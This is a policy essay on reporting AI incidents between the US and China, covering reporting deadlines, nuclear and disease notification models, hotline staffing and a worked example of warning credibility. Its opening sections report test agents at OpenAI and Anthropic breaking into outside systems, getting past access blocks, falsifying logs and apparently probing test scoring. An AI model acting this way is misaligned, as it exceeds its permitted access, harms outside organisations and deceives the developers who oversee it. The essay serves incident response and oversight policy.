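From 11 to 13 July, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. The research group METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI therefore could not have admitted responsibility during the first four days after the attack became public. If the victim had been a platform in Shanghai, Chinese investigators would have had those four days to reach their own conclusion about the attack.

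On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. Malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

In the Australian breach, a US company's model got into a foreign government's system. The internal OpenAI model, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public one, was researching medical spending on 18 June. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the government agency Services Australia, where it got past the blocks and retrieved non-public files, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI found no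 evidence that the model had reached patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, while Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable".

### How Australia found out

Documents tabled in the Australian parliament show where the time went.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
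|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal and OpenAI does not notice | 18 June to 12 August | 55 |
| OpenAI knows but Australia does not | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Services Australia has the warning but the prime minister's office does not | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

The 84 days in Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* cover the first two stages. That count uses the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the email. Using either country's dates for both gives 83 days. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August and may have found it a little earlier.

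OpenAI found the breach in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" that it began after the Hugging Face attack and might never have done otherwise.

The warning then went to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, admitted that staff checked it once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. The email arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, and the agency's security team opened it almost 36 hours later. The following Tuesday, 15 September, the team confirmed the flaw, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) and took the portal offline. The AI Safety Institute and the prime minister's office heard about it on Saturday 19 September.

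Marles's meeting with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month did not make up for the missing report. They met about a week before the government received formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

Australia is a close American ally, and OpenAI had offered it a briefing and supporting evidence. A Chinese ministry that received the same email from an American company might have taken longer to decide whether it was a hoax, a trap or a genuine admission.

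### What companies must tell their own governments

Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that domestic reporting must come first, but a system for it barely exists. Four sets of rules come closest.

| Rules | Who reports, and when the clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, in force since January 2026 | The developer, on discovering a "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
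| New York, from January 2027 | The developer, on determining that an incident occurred | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The developer, on learning that its model was involved | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules, in force since November 2025 | The operator of the affected network, on discovering the incident | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 2 for central government bodies, 4 for most others |

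If each set of rules had applied to the Medicare breach and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August, California's deadline would have been 27 August, making the email of 10 September 14 days late. The email would have been 26 days late under New York's rule and 24 days late under the EU's five-day rule. The Chinese rules would have set no deadline for OpenAI, but they would have required Services Australia to report within hours of discovering the breach. The agency took four days after opening the email to tell the Signals Directorate.

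Probably none of the four applied. California's law covers model theft or tampering that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke the deception. A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. Some aggregate health statistics and a list of file names fall far short of that. New York's law largely adopted California's definitions and had not taken effect. The EU's rules are wider, but OpenAI could have disputed that they applied because the victim was in Australia and the model was internal.

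It is less clear whether the Hugging Face attack had to be reported. The agents falsified logs, which might count as deceiving their developer under Californian law, though OpenAI's lawyers could dispute the level of risk. The EU's code expressly mentions cyberattacks. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI had signed the EU's code, yet said the AI community lacked a clear standard for reporting misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions).

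China has the shortest reporting deadlines, but its rules cover damage to networks and require whoever runs the network to report it. They apply only when the harm is fairly serious, such as direct losses of 5 million yuan or a leak of a million people's data. If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into an American hospital while the company's own computers kept working normally, these rules would give the company little reason to report the break-in.

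These deadlines all start when somebody discovers the incident, so none would have shortened the first 55 days. They never start for a company that never reviews its agents' activity. The rules also don't require a government to pass a report to another country. The federal government conducts the talks with China, but California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which may forward them to Washington but does not have to.

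Australia had no rule of its own for this case. According to HeadTopics, the breach broke no existing Australian law, and the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and another is to give legal protection to companies that disclose incidents and near misses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The recommendations do not yet create a duty to report, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes. The government plans to introduce legislation in parliament in 2027 and have a new regulator enforce it.

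Protecting companies that report honestly may speed up reporting as much as a short deadline would. A company that expects a fine or prosecution has good reason to wait until it is certain, and its lawyers will require strong evidence. But if the protection is too generous, a careless company could escape all consequences by reporting promptly. The Australian review also suggests exploring a criminal offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The two ideas could work together if the law didn't penalise companies for reporting but still punished carelessness.

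### Choosing the label

How a company labels an event largely determines who else hears about it. OpenAI handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident. The Next Web reports that it treated a separate episode involving a wiki as a case of misalignment, more like a research finding. Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known about the wiki episode for weeks before it became public. The Next Web considers the distinction real because only the Hugging Face attack had security consequences for an outside party. Even so, a government that hears only about security incidents would miss early signs that a model is hard to control.

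OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such behaviour on 16 September. It aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Cases that affect outsiders go on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice as soon as possible, according to Tom's Hardware. The delay is sensible because announcing a flaw before the victim has fixed it invites other attackers. But it means the cases that matter most to foreign governments become public last, so those governments depend on private warnings.

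The victim can also give an incident a misleading label. Services Australia rated the Medicare breach "low" in impact, and a briefing for the minister said it had no regulatory implications. The rating was fair as a measure of damage, but it did not reflect that a foreign company's software had entered a government system without anyone telling it to, which is why the prime minister was soon discussing the breach at the United Nations. Victims will keep making this mistake if the reporting form covers only damage.

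*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh of the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes a narrow definition of an AI incident: a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. The definition excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse at its job, and clearly hostile acts that investigators attribute to a state. Elmgren and Koh would keep notification voluntary.

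This definition suits a line that handles only emergencies. The Medicare breach would not qualify, because it endangered nobody and taking one old website offline was not a large-scale response. The incidents at Anthropic probably wouldn't qualify either. The definition would leave out the small intrusions from which two governments could learn how their reporting works, though they could still share those in the regular non-emergency exchanges that Elmgren and Koh also recommend.

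### Where to set the threshold

The American proposal of September would cover incidents that could threaten national security, but Bessent did not say how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* suggests that it could include warnings about rogue AI anywhere in the world and about any autonomous act that the other side might take for an attack. The second criterion is useful because it depends on how the event looks to the other side. If national security were the only criterion, each government could decide that an embarrassing event did not qualify.

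Three of the specialists quoted by VOA suggested different criteria for reporting an incident. Triolo thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. This would have covered all three of the 2026 cases if the victims had been Chinese. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, which would exclude the Medicare breach and perhaps all three cases. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. All three cases belong in her first group, but she did not say how serious an accident must be to warrant a report.

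Five triggers seem worth considering, and each can fail in either direction.

| Trigger | Cost of setting it too low | Cost of setting it too high |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a system in the other country | A flood of trivial notices, and a ready excuse for spies | The victim finds the intruder first and suspects an attack |
| Harm to critical infrastructure | A notice for every outage that involves some AI software | The warning comes after the blackout |
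| Loss of control in testing | Companies test less, or record less | Nobody hears until the agents have left the laboratory |
| Theft of a model | A notice for every failed burglary | The thief has copied the model and passed it on |
| Any link to nuclear systems | Officials reveal weak points over a harmless fault | A government misreads a fault as the start of a first strike |

The main problem with the first trigger is that it could produce too many notices. If one test run in ten million ended with an agent inside a foreign system, a billion runs would produce 100 notices. Staff who receive 100 harmless notices may not read the next one carefully. A better version would count only cases where an agent got past a block, as one did in Australia. This would exclude ordinary visits to public websites, such as that agent's contact with three other Australian bodies, which Marles described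 as "entirely normal".

Governments should report an AI agent that gains access to infrastructure, even if it has done no damage. If an agent is inside a power grid's control system, for example, the grid's engineers can't respond until they know about it. The governments need to agree on a short list of what counts as infrastructure, perhaps power, water, hospitals and banking, or each side will stretch the term to include any company it cares about.

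The reporting threshold is hardest to set for loss of control in testing. Researchers deliberately provoke models to misbehave, and a good test finds bad behavior. If every finding went to a rival, the laboratory that tested most thoroughly would appear the most dangerous, and the rival would learn what the newest models can do. A sensible rule is to report a model that gets out of its test environment, because it could then be in anyone's network, and to treat one that lies to its examiners inside a sealed environment as a research result.

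A government that warns its rival about a stolen model may be warning the thief. The Straits Times reports that on 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through "distillation", or training on another model's output, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. China called the accusation groundless. If the theft trigger covered distillation, the two governments would soon be using the channel for a trade dispute. The channel would be more useful for reporting the theft of a complete model by criminals or terrorists, which worries both governments. A government should send a notice only once investigators have at least some reason to rule out the other side.

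With nuclear systems, a false alarm does far less harm than silence. As a rough rule, officials should send a notice when the chance that silence will cause a dangerous misreading, multiplied by the harm that would follow, exceeds the harm of sending it. If a misreading would do 50 times as much harm as the notice, they should send it when the chance of a misreading is above 2%. If it would do 10,000 times as much harm, a chance of one in 10,000 is enough. Nobody can calculate these figures precisely, but they show why one threshold for all five triggers would be a mistake. Sisson thinks both leaders should hear of nuclear incidents quickly, which is consistent with the immediate notice that Washington and Moscow promised each other in 1971.

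### The nuclear accident model

A reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not tell other countries until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The United States, China and Russia are all parties to it.

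The convention applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or probably will, and the material has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could matter for another country's safety. The government concerned must then notify the countries at risk "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, followed by details such as the likely cause, the size of the release and the weather. The convention sets no deadline in hours and no radiation threshold for reporting. It does not require governments to report accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five recognised nuclear powers said they would do so voluntarily.

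Large accidents are rare, so it is difficult to judge how well governments have complied. Japan informed the agency about Fukushima on the day the disaster began in March 2011, but South Korea complained the next month that it had received no warning before the plant's operator released contaminated water into the sea. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear plant at Mayak. Russia denied responsibility, and no government has admitted to the release. The levels were low enough for a government to argue that the release did not "matter" and that it therefore had no duty to report it.

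Much of this would transfer well to AI. Governments must give notice when harm may cross a border, so they would not have to discuss purely domestic AI failures. They must do so before anyone is certain, and they report facts about the event without assigning blame. Washington and Beijing have both accepted these terms for a technology they regard as sensitive.

Nuclear accident reporting is an imperfect model for AI incidents because AI incidents are harder to detect. Radioactive dust sets off instruments in other countries whether or not the responsible government cooperates, and a laboratory can often tell what kind of plant it came from. A government that hides a nuclear accident therefore expects its neighbours to find out. An AI agent leaves traces mainly on the victim's and developer's computers, and these may not show who sent it. Nuclear plants are also few, large and well known,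 and their staff notice an explosion at once, whereas the company that caused the Medicare breach didn't notice it for eight weeks. Excluding weapons, as the nuclear rules do, would also work badly for AI, since a military AI agent in a power grid is at least as alarming as a civilian one.

### The disease model

The International Health Regulations take a different approach. The World Health Organization (WHO) revised them in 2005, after an outbreak of the respiratory disease SARS that China had been slow to report. A few diseases, among them smallpox and new types of human influenza, always require notice. For anything else, officials ask four questions:

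1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. It has 48 hours to assess urgent reports. The WHO can also ask a government to verify rumours or press reports, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours. A government that is unsure can consult the WHO in confidence without formally notifying it.

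Questions suit unfamiliar events better than a list of harms, because nobody in 2005 could have listed the next disease. An AI version might ask whether the harm is serious, whether the system did something its developer had not intended, whether it has entered or could enter another country's systems, and whether that country could mistake it for an attack. The Medicare breach gets a yes on the second and third questions, even though the damage was slight. The Hugging Face attack gets a yes on the first two and probably the third, because the platform has users worldwide. The Anthropic breaches were unintended and looked like attacks to anyone who found them. All three would therefore qualify, whereas not all would under a test of damage alone. This could again produce too many notices, since almost any agent that strays into another country's systems does something unintended. Requiring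 that the agent got past a block would help here too.

Compliance with the health rules has been uneven. On 31 December 2019 the WHO's office in China noticed a public statement by Wuhan's health authority about cases of pneumonia. The WHO asked for verification on 1 January and received details on 3 January, later than the rules allow. Possible causes of China's delay include local officials' reluctance to pass bad news upwards, which a 24-hour deadline for the national government does little to change. AI companies may be just as reluctant to report bad news to their governments.

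South Africa had the opposite experience. In November 2021 its scientists promptly reported a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron, and within days many countries banned travellers from southern Africa. The regulations tell governments to avoid unnecessary restrictions but set no penalty for ignoring this. An American or Chinese official would have a similar worry, for example that a rival would use a candid notice to justify banning the products of the company involved. Australia's proposed protection for disclosures addresses the same fear within one country. Washington and Beijing could promise not to use a notice as grounds for sanctions, though they would have to accept that investigators may find the same facts independently.

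In the disease model, the WHO is a neutral body that can ask a government about a rumour. The planned channel has no such body, so one rival has to question the other directly. The disease model also assumes that the reporting country did not make the disease, but an AI agent has an owner, so reporting an incident is partly an admission of fault. It might also be hard to win support for the model in Washington, because the United States left the WHO in January 2026.

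### When the clock should start

A workable rule could take its trigger from the nuclear convention (harm has crossed or may cross a border) and its questions and deadlines from the health regulations. If a company had 72 hours to tell its government, and the government had 48 hours to assess the report and another 24 to notify the other side, the whole process would take at most six days. In the Medicare case, Canberra would have received the notice by 18 August, more than three weeks earlier than it did.

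But Australia would still have lost the 55 days in which nobody at OpenAI had noticed the incident. To shorten that delay, governments would have to require companies to monitor their running agents and review the records within a fixed time. The requirement would cost companies money, and they would find more incidents to report. It would also have to apply to internal models, because all three 2026 cases arose in testing or training.

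Even six days may be too long when a flaw hasn't been fixed. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said that the time between the discovery of a flaw and its first use by attackers had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics. For the most serious triggers, a government could send a short warning as soon as it has good reason to suspect a problem, and send its assessment later. China's domestic rules already work this way. An operator that doesn't yet know the cause of an incident must report the basic facts on time and add the rest later.

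According to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, Australian assistant minister Andrew Charlton said that incident reports should be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's report on the Medicare breach had failed on all three counts. Timeliness and completeness conflict, because a complete report would have taken longer to write. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, recommends that the U.S. and Chinese governments also consult and review events after an incident. If they agreed to this, an early warning could be brief and even partly wrong, since both sides would expect to correct it.

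## Setting up and using an AI incident channel

Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* distinguishes measures that make an AI-powered military crisis less likely from measures that limit the harm once one has begun. An AI incident channel mainly helps limit the harm from a crisis already under way. How well it works depends on practical details, such as who is on duty at the other end and what that person may say without asking a superior.

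Washington and Beijing have settled few of these details in public. Bessent told CNBC in September that the two sides still had to discuss protocols for the "incident line", according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. The plan may be very modest. Politico reported that the proposed line would in practice connect Bessent directly with He Lifeng, according to the Hong Kong news site HK01. They can get a decision quickly, but they live 12 or 13 time zones apart, and neither could interpret technical evidence such as a server log.

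### Who should answer

A line between leaders carries the most authority, and only leaders can settle some questions, such as whether to call off a retaliation. But few incidents deserve a president's attention, and a call at that level makes a small accident look like a crisis. Military lines are staffed at all hours, yet Beijing has tended to cut them first when relations worsen. Foreign ministries know how to word a careful message but have to ask others what happened. Technical agencies could investigate, but they rarely have permission to talk to a rival government.

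Elmgren and Koh propose that two civilian agencies run each end of the channel. On the American side, the State Department would lead with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models. On the Chinese side, either the Foreign Ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main AI regulator, or the CAC would lead. The American arrangement copies the nuclear risk reduction centre, which has a State Department director and a military deputy, except that the deputy would come from CAISI.

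Some incidents would still need a military line. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, imagines an American autonomous craft that loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. The US Navy would want to tell Chinese officers that whatever the craft does next is unintended, and involving a civilian regulator would only delay the message. Godek and Elmgren would adapt the existing defence channels for such cases. For other incidents, they propose a standing dialogue with subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity staff. They model this dialogue on the maritime consultations, which is slightly worrying because China cancelled those in 2022.

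Finding suitable agencies is difficult in both capitals. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which the officials who understand frontier models often lack power, and those with power often can't evaluate a model.

| Agency | What it could bring | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| US Treasury | Leads the talks and is close to the president | Has a small staff and little history with AI |
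| US State Department | Runs the American end of the nuclear risk reduction centre | Cannot test a model |
| CAISI | Has testing expertise and regular contact with the leading companies | Has no power to compel them |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Knows how to defend networks and infrastructure | Was not built to judge how models behave |
| US National Security Agency (NSA) | Has deep cyber expertise and influence | Also attacks foreign networks |
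| Chinese Foreign Ministry | Represents China in AI talks | Lacks the technical staff, rank and budget to direct other agencies |
| CAC | Regulates AI services and can reach the top leadership quickly | Also controls online information for the party |
| CNCERT/CC, China's computer emergency centre | Handles technical incidents and helped write China's AI risk framework | Has no authority of its own over other ministries |
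| Chinese Ministry of Public Security | Enforces network security and investigates cybercrime | Shares the field with the CAC and the intelligence services |

The NSA would be a poor choice despite its skill, because a Chinese officer would treat every question from it as espionage. China's Ministry of State Security has the same problem.

CAISI has the right expertise, but its position is insecure. In April 2026, the White House forced out its new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations temporarily. According to Asia Society, American officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers, so staff at the two desks would start without a working relationship. China has no real equivalent of CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network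 of institutes, some of which test models, but it does no testing itself.

A Chinese proposal avoids part of this problem by starting with a smaller step. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, suggests that the relevant agencies first name emergency contact points, which could later grow into a formal crisis mechanism. Xiao also sees a gap between expertise and authority, but places much of the expertise outside government, in companies and universities. Each government could name contacts without first deciding which agency is responsible for AI. The weakness is that a named person is not always available.

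According to the newsletter aisafetychina, another Chinese scholar, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, wants the two sides to exchange incident reports and says China would not accept a passive role in a system that Washington defines alone. The two governments would therefore have to write the forms and rules together, even if an American draft already exists.

The best arrangement is probably a permanent desk in each government, staffed by a diplomat and a technician, with Bessent and He making the decisions that the desks can't. The American desk would also need to keep running after an election. For US-China relations generally, Freeman and McFarland suggest a nonpartisan coordinator attached to the National Security Council who would stay on when the president changes. That official could also supervise the desk.

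### What the desks would need

**Text is better than voice for the first messages.** A server address read aloud over a bad line is easy to get wrong, and text leaves more time to think. Text also lets a receiver confirm that a message has arrived without formally replying to it, an idea Freeman and McFarland credit to Ruhl. A junior officer in Beijing could acknowledge a message this way without seeming to negotiate with Americans. Voice is better later, when senior officials want to question each other.

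Staffing one position on the channel around the clock takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and staff take holidays and fall ill. Two positions take ten people, which is cheap for a government, but those people also need permission to act. Both sides could agree in advance on a few messages that staff may send without further approval, such as "we have told the company to stop the system".

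Each desk should sign its messages with a secret key, because software can now imitate a minister's voice and a criminal who faked a warning could set two governments against each other. The signature would prove where a message came from, but not that it is true. The governments could hand over the keys in person through their embassies, as Washington and Moscow did for their first hotline.

**Translation.** Each side could write in its own language, as on the Moscow hotline, and a numbered form would leave less to translate. Server addresses, file fingerprints and times in an agreed time zone would need no translation. Elmgren and Koh suggest building the form from existing work, including the OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents. For the severity scale, the drafters could consult China's AI Safety Governance Framework, whose 2025 edition introduced a system for grading risks.

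**Secrecy.** If country A's desk isn't allowed to share a message, the hospital's engineers can't use it. Computer emergency teams already use colour labels to limit how far recipients may share a message, and the desks could label each line of a message this way. Every hospital in country A could then receive the addresses of infected machines, while only ten officials would see the company's name.

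**Routine traffic.** Besides test messages, the desks need regular exchanges with some content, and industry already has terms for these. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes between continuously sharing safety knowledge, formally reporting an incident, and responding to it. Elmgren and Koh draw on these distinctions in a three-tier scheme for how the desks would use the channel in each case.

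The first exchanges can be undemanding. Kyle Chan of Brookings recommends "selective sharing", which could begin with incidents that are already public, China Daily reported. The two desks might compare how each would have reported the Hugging Face attack. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also for Brookings, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose that specialists from both governments meet regularly and perhaps promise to contact each other between meetings when something urgent happens. They want no bargaining in these exchanges. Kelly and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, likewise refer to the need for "a habit of talking" in their title.

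### A first message

In the invented hospital case, an AI agent from a company in Country B has broken into hospitals in its rival, Country A. Six hours later, A has traced the traffic to B, whose government still knows nothing. A's desk might send this:

> **Incident 1, message 1, sent at hour 6.** At hour 0 a storage system that serves eleven hospitals failed. Someone had logged in with a valid password, copied patient records and changed the system's settings. The traffic came from four servers in your country, whose addresses are attached. We do not know whether a person ordered this, whether an AI system carried it out, or whether the intruder has entered other networks. The hospitals are using paper records and sending some ambulances elsewhere. We have blocked the four addresses and have taken no action against networks in your country. We ask you to confirm receipt within 15 minutes.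 We also ask you to find whoever rents the servers, have them stop what is running there, and make sure they keep all records. We request a first answer within two hours, even if it is incomplete.

The message accuses nobody. Elmgren and Koh would keep attribution off the channel altogether, and past experience supports them. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* points out that the 2015 promise on commercial cybertheft depended on "intent", which neither government trusted the other to judge. Server addresses are less open to dispute than intent.

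A also chooses not to explain how investigators traced the traffic or to mention the old leak they think the password came from. The request to keep records matters because a frightened company may wipe its machines before it calls its lawyers. B can tell from the sentence about taking no action that it still has time.

### The next 18 hours

| Hour | What happens |
|---|---|
| 6:10 | B's duty officer confirms receipt, which needs no approval |
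| 7:30 | B's technicians identify the company and wake its head of security |
| 8:00 | B replies that it has found the company and ordered it to stop the system. It does not yet know who gave the system its orders, and promises another message at hour 11 |
| 8:20 | The company stops the agent and finds a second copy, which has entered a blood-testing laboratory in A |
| 8:45 | B warns A about the laboratory |
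| 9:30 | A's engineers shut the intruder's account before anything fails there |
| 11:00 | B writes that it is still questioning its own military and intelligence services and has nothing new |
| 13:00 | A newspaper in A reports that B has attacked the hospitals |
| 14:00 | Senior officials speak by telephone for the first time and agree to say publicly that both governments are investigating |
| 16:00 | B sends the company's records, including the task it had set the agent and every account and setting the agent touched |
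| 19:00 | A's engineers use the list to restore the storage system |
| 22:00 | B reports that its military and intelligence services deny any part in the intrusion |
| 24:00 | A lowers its alert but continues to investigate, and the desks set a date for a joint review |

The 8:45 message was the most useful. B sent it before anyone had established who was to blame, and it saved the laboratory. If B had waited until hour 22, when it could give a complete, approved account, the blood tests would probably have failed as well.

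The message at hour 11 contained no news, but it kept the promise B had made at hour 8. By hour 13, a minister in A was facing angry reporters and needed a reason not to promise revenge.

B's statement at hour 22 is the weakest item on the list because the duty officer can only repeat what the intelligence services have told the desk, and a service that had run a secret operation might lie to its own foreign ministry.

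### What a warning is worth

A message from B can help even if A doesn't completely believe it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that A's analysts initially think there is an 80% chance the intrusion was deliberate. They expect B to say "it was an accident" after 90% of real accidents, but also after 30% of deliberate attacks, because attackers sometimes lie.

Imagine 100 intrusions like this one. Eighty are deliberate and 20 are accidents. B claims an accident in 24 of the deliberate cases (30% of 80) and in 18 of the real accidents (90% of 20). A therefore receives 42 such messages, and 24 of them are lies:

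$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.24}{0.42} \approx 57\%$$

The bare message has lowered A's estimate from 80% to 57%, but A still thinks an attack is more likely than not.

Now suppose B must send evidence with its claim, and a government behind a deliberate attack could produce convincing evidence only 5% of the time. The number of lies falls from 24 to 4 while the 18 honest messages remain, so 4 of the 22 messages, or about 18%, are lies.

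| What A receives | Deliberate cases | Accidents | Chance it was deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| A bare claim of accident | 24 | 18 | 57% |
| A claim with evidence | 4 | 18 | 18% |
| No claim, where A expected a bare one | 56 | 2 | 97% |

The last row shows the risk of staying quiet. Once a channel exists and A expects an honest neighbour to use it, B's silence makes A more suspicious.

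The calculation depends on how hard the evidence is to fake. The password and the changed settings prove that B has found the right agent, but an intelligence service that had sent the agent would know them too. A list of every system the agent entered is better evidence, because a real attacker who shared it would give up access it had worked to get, and A could check it against its own networks. If investigators later found a hidden entry point that B had left out, they would have reason to distrust the rest of B's evidence.

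Demanding evidence can keep out honest warnings, because an honest government may not have the evidence ready. If B could supply convincing evidence in time after only half of real accidents, A would receive 10 honest messages and 4 lies, and the estimate would fall only to 29%. A should therefore accept an early warning without evidence and expect the evidence later, as in the timeline.

Starting beliefs matter even more. During a stand-off at sea, A might begin 95% sure that an incident was an attack. A bare message would then lower that estimate only to 86%, and even the harder evidence would lower it only to 51%. Because the channel is least persuasive during such stand-offs, when the two countries need it most, its staff should build up a record of honest messages in quiet years. One exposed lie could ruin that record. If A came to expect a claim of accident after 90% of attacks, the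 same rate as after real accidents, the message would not change its estimate.

The calculation leaves out a third possibility, that criminals sent the agent. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* proposes a standing channel through which leaders can ask whether an apparent signal reflects official policy, a machine's error or malicious manipulation. Evidence that B's government gave no order would not show A whether it faced an error or manipulation.

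### How the channel could fail

A desk usually shows signs before it stops replying. It may confirm test messages but never answer the questions in them, or reply more slowly whenever tariffs rise. ChinaTalk suggests that the military call Beijing refused could foreshadow an AI hotline that nobody uses. Automatic receipts would help a little, and so would a second route for messages. Freeman and McFarland recommend unofficial groups such as the US-China Military-to-Military Initiative, whose members are retired generals and admirals. Such groups could pass on a concern within days, but are unlikely to do so within the hours that the hospitals had. IST's CATALINK project aims to build a resilient communications system for crises, which would help if a conflict damaged the normal lines, but not if the other side chose to ignore messages.

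With too many false alarms, real warnings would sit unopened, as OpenAI's did in Australia. The two desks should track what share of notices turn out to be harmless and how long the receiver takes to open each one. If both rise together, the threshold for sending notices is too low.

A government could also use the line to deceive, for example by sending a calm message about an accident so that the victim waits while the intruder moves deeper into its systems. A should be suspicious if the explanation arrives sooner than any investigation could have finished, or if it covers only what A has already revealed. Tailoring a story is harder if B sends a digital fingerprint of the company's records as soon as it has copied them, and the records themselves hours later. If the records match the fingerprint, B didn't rewrite them after reading A's questions, though it could have forged them before.

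Intelligence gathering is harder to spot because investigators and spies ask similar questions. B needs to know which of A's machines the agent reached, but not how A monitors its networks. If B's desk staff keep asking about the monitoring, they are probably gathering intelligence for someone else. Xiao would include AI vulnerabilities in what the two countries report to each other, but the receiver's hackers could exploit any flaw that engineers haven't yet fixed. The sender could explain how to block an attack without explaining how to carry it out.

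Leaks mostly harm later use of the channel. In the hospital case, a newspaper got the story at hour 13, possibly from the hospitals' own staff. Had it printed B's messages, the harm would have been much worse, because the company would hesitate to hand over its records next time and B's officers would write for the public instead of for A's engineers. Messages that become shorter and vaguer after a leak are a sign of this harm.

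Some incidents will move too fast for a duty desk to investigate. If an agent doubles its copies every hour, it has 64 by hour 6, when A sends its first message, and more than 300 by 8 hours 20 minutes, when the company would stop the original. Ruhl describes an AI system in a third country that gathers money on the stock markets and tries to enter critical infrastructure, and thinks Washington and Beijing might have only minutes to act together. In that time, a duty desk could pass a request to stop the system straight to the company or the data centre, if the governments had agreed beforehand that such a request needs no explanation. That would give a rival some power to interrupt a country's businesses, so the agreement would need to limit each stop to an hour or two unless the home government extended it.

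A channel could carry offers of help as well as warnings, and that help may come from an unexpected place. Xiao notes that an open-source Chinese model, made by Z.ai, helped contain the Hugging Face attack.

### What crisis exercises have found

The exercise closest to the hospital case comes from RAND, a US research institute. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. The players acted as the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and had to recommend a response to a crisis.

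The newsletter *FP! Week In Review, Briefly #12* (2025) describes a scenario in which a cyberattack cripples American infrastructure and kills dozens of people, with no obvious culprit. The suspects include China, terrorists and a rogue AI, and each would call for a radically different response. The newsletter concludes that officials' usual plans fail when they can't tell who attacked. An honest answer from Beijing could rule out one suspect early, but only if officials had reason to believe it.

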